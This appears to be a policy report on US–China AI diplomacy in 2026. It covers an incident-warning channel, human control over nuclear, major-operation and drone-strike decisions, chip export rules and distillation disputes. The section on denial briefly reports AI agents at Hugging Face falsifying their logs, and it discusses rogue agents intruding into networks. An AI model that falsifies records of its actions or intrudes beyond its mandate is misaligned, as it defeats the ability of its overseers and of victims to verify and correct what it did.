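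The convention benefits from governments knowing that they can't hide a large radiation release for long. A Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion, before Moscow had admitted anything. The victim of an AI intrusion, by contrast, may not notice it. The convention also lets states send notices through the IAEA. Washington would probably refuse to give an international body such a role in AI, since White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

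The most discouraging precedent is China's refusal to hold a call between the two defence chiefs in February 2023. The Pentagon requested the call on 4 February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The two countries had had a defence telephone link since 2008, but China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking.

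### False alarms, secrets, denial and silence

Serious incidents are rare, so even careful officials would send many unnecessary warnings. Suppose American companies reported 1,000 events a year, of which five really mattered to China. If officials recognised 90 per cent of those five and wrongly passed on 2 per cent of the rest, Beijing would receive about 24 notices, of which fewer than one in five would matter. A stricter threshold might cut the wrong notices to 0.2 per cent but catch only 60 per cent of the real cases. Beijing would then receive about five notices, three of which mattered, and would miss two important incidents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off between false alarms and missed incidents. Technical staff can dismiss a false alarm more easily than leaders can, so a good answer is to set a low threshold for notifying staff and a high one for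 notifying leaders.

Disclosure is a harder problem, because if Washington reports that an American agent broke into a certain kind of control system, Beijing learns what American models can do and which systems are weak. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The first message can leave out the method and give only the time, the type of target, whether the agent is still active and whom to contact. But a victim trying to remove an intruder needs technical details, such as the addresses it connects from. The sender would have to release some of those quickly, even if they revealed sensitive information, particularly if an agent from one of its own companies had caused the damage.

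A government could also order an attack and then blame a rogue agent. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Logs would help, but the agents at Hugging Face falsified theirs. An early warning is better evidence, because a government that reports an intrusion before the victim has noticed it gives up secrecy, which an attacker would rarely do. Stopping the agent is better still, because the victim can see whether the intrusion ends. Neither proves innocence, so a government that receives a warning should still keep its defences up.

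China's refusal to take a call in 2023 supports the objection that it may stay silent in a crisis, and no design fully answers that objection. A written notice is somewhat more reliable than a call, though, because it informs the recipient even if nobody replies. In 2023, a message explaining what had happened could still have arrived. Regular test messages and a permanent duty desk would also make answering more routine and less of a political concession. Beijing might still order its staff not to respond, and any work that depends on an exchange, such as a joint search for the source of an attack, would then fail when the two countries most needed it.

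### The channel and the five tests

The channel's main weakness is domestic reporting. China requires victims of cyber incidents to report them rapidly, and two American states have passed reporting laws for developers, but neither national government clearly requires a developer to report that its own agent has attacked someone. The two governments could open the channel without such a duty, but as the Australian case shows, they might then have little to share.

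Neither side can verify that the other is reporting everything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification, and prefers to judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Victims will discover some unreported incidents themselves. If China found an American AI agent in its networks without having been warned, it would know that either the company or Washington had failed, but not which.

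Warning each other about serious incidents would have little effect on the balance of power, as Lonergan also finds. Washington would probably send more notices at first, because the known incidents of 2026 mostly involved American models. That could embarrass Washington, but it would not slow American development.

Cheating does little harm as long as neither government relaxes its defences because of a message. If we assign invented values of 5 to K (both report honestly) and −0.2 to C (only the rival cheats), the channel is worth having when the rival is more than about 4 per cent likely to comply. If a government believed a false claim of accident and held back its defences, C might be −5, and the required probability would rise to 50 per cent.

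Bessent and He Lifeng can set up a basic channel themselves. Without any legislation, they could name a duty office in each country, agree on a one-page form and send a test message. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) shows that Washington was still preparing its proposal in October, a week after the summit. The two men have no authority to set up a line between the armed forces, and a federal requirement for American developers to report incidents would probably need an act of Congress. Until that requirement exists, the White House could ask the companies that signed its accord to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to search their agents' records for older ones.

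## Limits on autonomy in nuclear decisions, major operations and targeting

A government warned about a rogue AI agent wants to know whether a person ordered the agent's actions, and the question matters far more when the machine is armed. The United States and China have addressed this question twice, in a 2024 statement about nuclear weapons and in the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. Both refer to human control or involvement but do not specify how much a person has to do.

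An agreement could limit autonomy in decisions to use nuclear weapons, launch major operations, or carry out individual strikes. The two governments have put something in writing only about nuclear weapons, and they have agreed on nothing about individual strikes.

### How an attack happens, and what a person does in it

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, which together make up the targeting cycle:

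1. Find something that may be a target, such as a truck in a satellite image.
2. Identify it, for example as a missile launcher and not a milk tanker.
3. Track it as it moves.
4. Decide whether to attack it, with which weapon, and whether the attack would be lawful.
5. Attack.
6. Assess the damage and, if necessary, start again.

AI already does much of the work in the first three steps, because software can search far more images and radio intercepts than people can. It also helps with the decision by ranking targets and suggesting weapons. American forces used Anthropic's AI to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon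 maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, so officially a person made each of those decisions.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely flown drone is not autonomous if its operator chooses every target. An autonomous weapon does not need AI (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Israel's Harpy, for example, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives on any radar of the right type.

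A person can have three roles in such an attack. An operator may have to approve each strike before the weapon fires. A supervisor may watch the weapon, which attacks unless she stops it. Or a commander may approve the whole operation in advance by setting the area, the time and the kind of target, and may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

The roles differ most when the person fails to act in time, because the weapon still destroys the target under a supervisor but not under an operator who must approve each strike.

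### Nuclear use

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that the White House published this statement and the Chinese government's summary repeated it. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, but it is still the only limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

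The commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still detect a launch, calculate the missiles' targets and recommend a response. An American president might then have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. A leader who saw only the machine's conclusion and had no time to question it would be making the decision in little more than a formal sense.

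In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Human control worked because Petrov knew enough to doubt the warning and had a little time to do so.

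In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a wider promise to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. China has not joined it. An extended US–China statement could include a similar promise, such as having a person check any warning against a second, independent sensor before the warning reaches the leader.

US law contains little on AI in nuclear decisions. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy. A bipartisan 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass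 it.

The executive branch previously had a firmer rule. Guidance that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to a presidential nuclear decision. Trump's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", and its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The clearest public American prohibition has therefore probably ended, although the classified annex Trump ordered may restore the rule. Nothing suggests that he wants to automate a launch.

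China has no comparable public law. It has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which gave its leaders time to think. The Pentagon believes that China is now preparing some of its forces to fire when they detect an incoming attack, before the warheads land. Chinese leaders would then have only a few minutes to decide, as an American president does, and the same reason to worry about a false alarm.

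Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated the 2024 sentence in writing. But Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding implies that they still accept it, because a nuclear launch is the clearest example of a major military action. *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that in September Trump also called for arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China. Beijing has long refused such talks because its arsenal is much smaller, but it could promise human control over its warheads without revealing or reducing their number.

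### What Bessent said about major operations

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways during a single CNBC interview on 20 November, all quoted by The Straits Times:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

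He seemed to regard these as the same, but an officer would have to treat them very differently. If people must take part in any decision the AI makes, the rule applies to every strike. If a person only has to take part in launching a major operation, the rule doesn't restrict smaller attacks or what the machines do after the launch.

China's vaguer account doesn't settle which version is right. The Xinhua wording that Rediff quotes doesn't mention military decisions, and no written statement contains the understanding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations are major, as TechRadar's *US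 government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes.

### Two hundred drones in one hour

Suppose a commander approves an attack by 200 drones, which may search a marked area for one hour and destroy one recognised armoured vehicle each. That single approval may satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human launched the operation. It fails the first, because each drone then chooses its target without human involvement.

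Now suppose that an operator must approve each strike and needs 30 seconds to look at the image and answer. Two hundred approvals take 100 minutes. At the end of the hour, one operator has reviewed 120 proposed strikes, and the other 80 drones have not attacked. Two operators could finish in 50 minutes if the targets appeared at a steady rate. If the drones found all their targets in the first ten minutes, the commander would need ten operators to keep up.

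A supervisor who can only stop attacks has the same amount of time. If there is a strike every 18 seconds and each check takes 30 seconds, she can check 120 of the 200 strikes in an hour. The other 80 go ahead unchecked.

The table adds two invented assumptions: the software picks a wrong target one time in 20, and a person who checks a strike catches half of these mistakes.

| What the person does | Strikes checked | Strikes carried out | Wrong targets hit |
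|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the operation once | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Supervises and can stop strikes | 120 | 197 | 7 |
| Approves each strike | 120 | 117 | 3 |

All three arrangements involve a human and could satisfy a rule about launching operations, but the number of wrong targets ranges from 3 to 10. A commander who requires a single operator to approve each strike gives up about 40 per cent of the attack.

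The example also shows why size is a poor test of whether an operation is "major". An attack by 200 drones might be routine in a large war, while a single drone that sank an American destroyer in peacetime could start one. A commander could also avoid the rule by ordering 20 attacks of ten drones each. It would be better to define a major operation by its consequences. For example, the definition could cover any peacetime attack on the other country's forces or territory, and any attack on its nuclear forces at any time.

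An agreement would also have to specify how many targets, how large an area and how long a period one approval covers, and what the weapon does if it loses contact. An approval for one hour and 100 square kilometres keeps a human much more involved than one for a month and the whole western Pacific.

### American and Chinese policy on the single strike

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, sets American policy on individual strikes. It does not require a person to approve every attack, although many people, including some in the armed forces, believe it does. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an American colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements was "simply wrong" when he said in 2021 that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle.

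The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they are fielded. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

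The department reissued the directive in January 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version did not radically change the original policy. In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it again and ordered an annual review. That deadline had passed by the end of September, and no newer text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

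China divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it gave the unacceptable kind five features:

- enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- no way for anyone to stop it once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the circumstances or targets;
- an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect.

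Under China's definitions, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with the laws of war. Many analysts understand the definition of an unacceptable weapon to require all five of its features at once. If so, it would ban almost nothing a commander would want, because an indiscriminate weapon that nobody can stop endangers its own side.

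The 200 drones would probably be permissible under both policies. American officials could approve them after a senior review. Under the Chinese distinction, they would be acceptable as long as the commander could recall them, because they attack only armoured vehicles and stop after an hour. Both policies also expect people to be able to end an attack that goes beyond what they intended. The two governments could write a common rule on limits of time and area, and on stopping a weapon, without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy.

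Both armed forces are moving towards more autonomy, though. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV republished. It foresees a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

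US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each armed service will contribute a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

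The new command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned equipment on a large scale. People could still approve every strike, but that scale makes it difficult. If each operator can handle 120 approvals an hour, 10,000 drones that each find one target in the same hour would need more than 80 operators with working radio links.

Congress has some influence over these plans. A new combatant command needs legislation, although according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law. Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report regularly through 2029 on the lethal autonomous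 weapons it approves and deploys.

A company that supplies the AI is in a weak position to impose its own limits. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use.

### Geneva and the military AI summits

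The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

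American and Russian diplomats had first weakened the draft over about 15 hours of closed talks, according to the Washington Post's sources. They removed a requirement that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, and a provision that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

The treaty's members then held their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Early on 21 November, the talks instead ended with only a two-year extension for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,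 called this a "significant achievement" while acknowledging its limits. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

Russia did most to obstruct a stronger mandate, and the United States did not support binding rules either, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would leave its own programmes almost untouched.

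Bessent gave his interview on the last scheduled day of the conference. The US had just helped delete a human check on certain targets from a UN draft, so it is unlikely to have promised China human involvement in "any" military decision. The narrower versions of what he said are therefore more credible.

The two countries' records at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a separate and voluntary series, have gradually become more alike. Both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. The United States then promoted its own political declaration on military AI, which China did not join. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States was among about 60 countries that endorsed a "blueprint for action", which included human control over nuclear use. China did not endorse it, although two months later Xi accepted a similar sentence from Biden. At the third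 summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration, but neither the United States nor China did.

### Why a limit on strikes is hard to keep

Outside observers cannot see whether a person or a program chose a target. A remotely flown drone and an autonomous one may use the same airframe, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. An enemy could listen for radio signals, but these would not reliably distinguish the two, because an autonomous drone may also transmit video and some remotely flown drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which emits no radio signal. A News notes that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

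The researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy in 2013. A military would record each attack, including the sensor image and the operator's order, and give the other side only a short digital fingerprint computed from the record. If the two countries later disagreed about an attack, the military could release the record, and the other side could check that it matched the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since sharing the fingerprint, but not that the original record was true. The method might help with a peacetime incident, but it is hard to imagine either side keeping it up during a war.

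Human approval can also be too slow. Three missiles travelling at 300 metres a second would reach a ship 25 kilometres away in 83 seconds, but an operator who needs 30 seconds to approve each interception would need 90 seconds for all three. Navies therefore let defensive weapons fire automatically, and any workable limit would have to exempt them. Speed matters less in attacks on targets that will still be there in ten minutes. But an army that waits for approval will lose some exchanges to an opponent that doesn't, and the US and Chinese armed forces both say they are preparing for such an opponent.

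Jamming creates a stronger incentive to drop approval for each strike. If an enemy cuts the links to 120 of the 200 drones, a rule that requires such approval leaves only 80 that can attack, so the enemy can defeat most of the operation without shooting anything down. The other 120 could fly home, circle until they regain contact, or carry on within the marked area. A commander who lets them carry on is again approving every strike in advance, and can no longer recall the drones. The drones would then fail China's own condition that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. FAS reports that the Pentagon's original directive lists degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of unintended attacks.

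Even when the link works, people tend to defer to machines. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews could have stopped the launches, but they trusted the classification and had only seconds to question it. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, an account Israel's military disputed. Prompt Media is right to distinguish Lavender from an autonomous weapon, but the case shows that a person can formally approve a target with very little review.

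In the drone example, an operator who catches half of the software's mistakes lets three wrong strikes through. If she is tired and catches only one mistake in ten, she lets through five or six, about as many as if she had approved all 120 without looking, yet the log would still show 120 human decisions. Liao expects commanders to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

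### Rules about things both sides can observe

These difficulties rule out a treaty that depends on inspecting weapons software, but the two countries could agree on rules about what their forces declare, where they go and how they behave when they meet.

Each military could declare its doctrine on who may approve an attack by autonomous weapons, how long an approval lasts, and what a weapon does when it loses contact. A ship's captain who saw a Chinese drone approaching would then have some idea of whether it could attack without an order. Either government could lie, but armed forces train according to their doctrine, and a secret version that contradicted the declared one would confuse their own officers and might leak. Secrecy is the greater obstacle. According to NDTV, the only edition of the American targeting doctrine now public is the outdated 2018 one, and China usually publishes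 less.

Geographic limits depend on where a drone is, which can be observed without inspecting its software. The two countries could agree to keep armed autonomous vehicles away from each other's missile fields, early-warning sites and missile submarines in peacetime. Land sites would be easier to protect this way, since neither navy will reveal where its submarines are. A wider zone would be harder to agree on because of the dispute over Taiwan. The strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, Beijing considers the island its own territory, and both militaries particularly want drones there.

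Crisis rules would apply only when tension was high. Either leader could ask that, for a set period, both sides move their unmanned vehicles further apart and put a person in control of every armed one. Each side could see the other's vehicles move but would have to trust that a person had taken control. A government planning an attack could abuse such a request to clear the area, so the steps should be small and quick to reverse. These rules would fit naturally in the crisis-communication memorandum that the two armed forces are preparing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the Chinese statement about the memorandum as light on details, so negotiators may still have room to add them.

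Rules for encounters involving uncrewed ships and aircraft are probably the easiest of these measures to agree on. In 2014 the American and Chinese defence departments signed a memorandum on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet, but they wrote it with crewed ones in mind. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, near the American vessel that had launched it, and China returned it five days later. New rules could set a minimum distance, require a signal that a vehicle has no crew, forbid mock attacks, and say who recovers a damaged drone. Both navies would have radar records of any breach. The rules could leave aside who owns the waters, as existing rules for encounters at sea do.

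These rules would make it less likely that a machine's mistake starts a war, but none of them would keep a person in control of the 200 drones once a war had begun.

### The five tests at three levels

| Test | Nuclear use | Major operations | Single strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic practice | American policy in law; a written sentence from both governments | Commanders approve operations now, but no public rule defines "major" | Both policies allow weapons that select targets |
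| Verification | Almost none | Doctrine and movements only | Almost none |
| Balance | Little effect | Little effect if loosely defined | Hurts the side with more drones or weaker links |
| If the rival cheats | Still worth having | A small loss | Possibly a serious military loss |
| Who can deliver it | The two presidents | The presidents and their armed forces | The armed forces, and Congress for a lasting rule |

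Weak verification harms the nuclear limit least, because each country benefits from keeping a person in its own nuclear decisions. If a country gains 5 when both comply (K) and 1 when only the rival cheats (C), the promise is worth making however likely the rival is to break it, because both payoffs are positive. These values, like those below, are invented. C is arguably negative, because a country that keeps the promise gives up automatic retaliation, which might deter an enemy who hopes to kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, for that reason, though it still kept people in the chain. A country can get the same protection from submarines and clear rules on who takes command, without the danger that software starts a nuclear war.

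The result for major operations depends on how they are defined. Commanders already approve large attacks, so a loose rule would change almost nothing and put a side that followed it at almost no disadvantage. With K at 2 and C at −0.2, such a rule is worth having if the rival is more than about 9 per cent likely to comply. A stricter rule that also limited the time and area one approval could cover would prevent more accidents. But a side that followed it would lose more if its rival cheated, and neither side could easily tell whether the other was complying.

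A requirement that a human approve each strike does badly on almost every test. If K is 4 and C is −6, a country needs to be more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will comply, and it would have to stay that confident during a war without any reliable evidence. Each country still has its own reasons to require approval when there is time, because mistaken strikes kill civilians and its own troops and waste weapons.

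Bessent and He Lifeng cannot set any of these limits by themselves. Trump is commander-in-chief and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, so they could reaffirm the 2024 nuclear statement at the G20 summit in December. Hegseth's department and its Chinese counterpart would have to define major operations. Hegseth could change Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress, but a later defence secretary could reverse the change the same way.

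## Export controls, negotiators and the choice of forum

The two presidents could order several of these measures themselves, but their governments discuss AI within a trade negotiation that also covers chips, minerals and tariffs, so a dispute over any of those can stall the AI talks. In November 2026 the main dispute was over chips.

### The November chip rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described such rentals as "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States.

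On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop most of this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for 10^26. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small for frontier training, including many that only run finished models.

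The rule also covers chips already abroad. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from that date to get a licence. If a data centre operator won't identify its customers, its suppliers must assume a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because BIS considers diversion to China likely there. Shipments to buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports them every month.

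According to ChinaTalk, the rule doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. ChinaTalk cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who fears that a broad reading of this exemption would create a very large loophole.

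The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to restrict such services but that Congress has not enacted. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, and a court could agree.

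### How much computing power is at stake

In October 2026, before the rule existed, IFP forecast that China's AI computing power would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site that relays the South China Morning Post. Rented foreign chips would supply 2.8 million of the 8.8 million, up from about 1 million. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report of late November, gives the same forecast as shares, with nearly a third of the computing power coming from overseas rental and another 7 per cent from smuggling.

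IFP puts the present shares at nearly a quarter from rental and a further fifth from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The smuggling figures are hard to reconcile. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000 H100-equivalents, while 7 per cent of 8.8 million is about 620,000, and smuggled chips don't normally leave again. The figures in the two press reports may cover different things. In April, Epoch AI made its own median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025.

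ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share is slightly lower, at about a fifth of China's total in November. But rented chips tend to sit in large clusters, so they make up a third of the computing power that China could use to train its most advanced models. Nearly all the overseas capacity that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

Even if the rule ended all overseas rental, China would still have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 under IFP's forecast. That is more than it has today, but its computing power would grow much more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter.

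The rule's effect depends largely on enforcement, and Trump's position is unclear. Within days of the rule, he pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, its former chief executive and a prominent supporter of chip sales to China.

### Beijing complains but keeps the minerals moving

China objected at once. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 17 November that the restrictions "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said they departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified which understandings it meant. The September texts on AI contain no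 promises about chips, and Bloomberg takes "common understandings" to mean the trade truce.

A week later China passed up an easy chance to retaliate. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension was about to expire, which could have hurt American manufacturers, but Beijing extended it from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The relief is limited because exporters still need licences and China still forbids sales to American military users.

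Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch". China could use it when the truce expires on 10 January, when the minerals suspension expires on 27 January or when the 90-day licensing period ends in mid-February. The day after China's extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. A technical group that needed six months without further escalation to agree on a method for counting compute would be unlikely to get them.

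### Do the controls help the talks?

Anthropic's officials think that export controls give the United States more influence over China by preserving its lead in AI. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and the tools to make them is the most significant factor Washington can control in keeping that lead (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He also warned against trading advanced chips for Chinese minerals, because Beijing would keep such a bargain only until it could make the chips itself. Anthropic also argues that a larger lead leaves the United States more room to be careful, because American companies feel pressure to skip precautions, and both governments hesitate to require them, when Chinese laboratories are close behind.

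Critics reply that the controls remove China's reason to take part. According to the essay in The Cairo Review, American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime, and no guardrails can be acceptable worldwide without the Chinese government and its companies. The essay quotes Amodei's 2017 warning, given before he founded Anthropic, that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

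The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A control gives negotiators leverage only if they can offer to relax it. If Washington means to keep the controls whatever China does, as Chhabra recommends, China gains nothing by making concessions on safety. Anthropic argues for bargaining from strength, but its position leaves American negotiators with little to offer.

The critics' strongest claim also goes too far, since China agreed to the dialogue after four years of chip controls and extended the minerals suspension after the latest ones. But the controls would do most harm if Beijing were asked to disclose something sensitive, and nobody has yet asked it to in these talks. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model on 10,000 rented H100s in Malaysia, an honest report of the run would show Washington that a data centre was supplying about 13 times the amount that requires a licence.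 If the operator had no licence, the report would be evidence against the operator. Smaller laboratories, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, have the most to lose because they lack the chip stockpiles of Alibaba or Tencent and must keep releasing models to raise money.

The rule could also be the basis of a bargain. According to ChinaTalk, BIS will judge licence applications case by case and has published no criteria. It could approve some overseas rentals on condition that Beijing reports the large training runs done there. Chinese laboratories would keep part of their supply, and Washington would learn how the chips were being used, which it would not learn by refusing outright. Neither government appears to have proposed this. Although American critics of China would call it a reward for evasion and Beijing would dislike asking a foreign agency for permission, it is one of the few offers that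 would give China a reason to be open.

Such a bargain needs a steady American policy, which Washington has not had. In January 2026 the administration reopened sales to China of the H200, a chip one step behind Nvidia's best, while Congress was considering limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the two moves sent mixed signals about American aims. China then effectively blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, so permission to buy an older chip may be worth little in negotiations.

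### The accusations of copying

The second American grievance is distillation. In September the security agencies alleged "aggressive, malicious" copying, after years of complaints from the laboratories. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation attacks" that extract American innovations, and Chhabra told the Senate that they use the method to make up for their shortage of chips. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, so a Chinese laboratory would have to hide its identity or use an intermediary to obtain outputs from Anthropic's models. China rejects the accusation.

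IFP estimates that the American advantage in training compute is about 16 to 1 but that the best Chinese models are only six and a half months behind, and it names distillation as a key reason the gap is so small. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan, the Brookings researcher, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they do not fully explain China's progress. He argued that copying improves a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers. His account is more convincing, since a laboratory needs considerable skill to get that close with so few chips, whatever it copies, and the companies alleging distillation compete with those they accuse.

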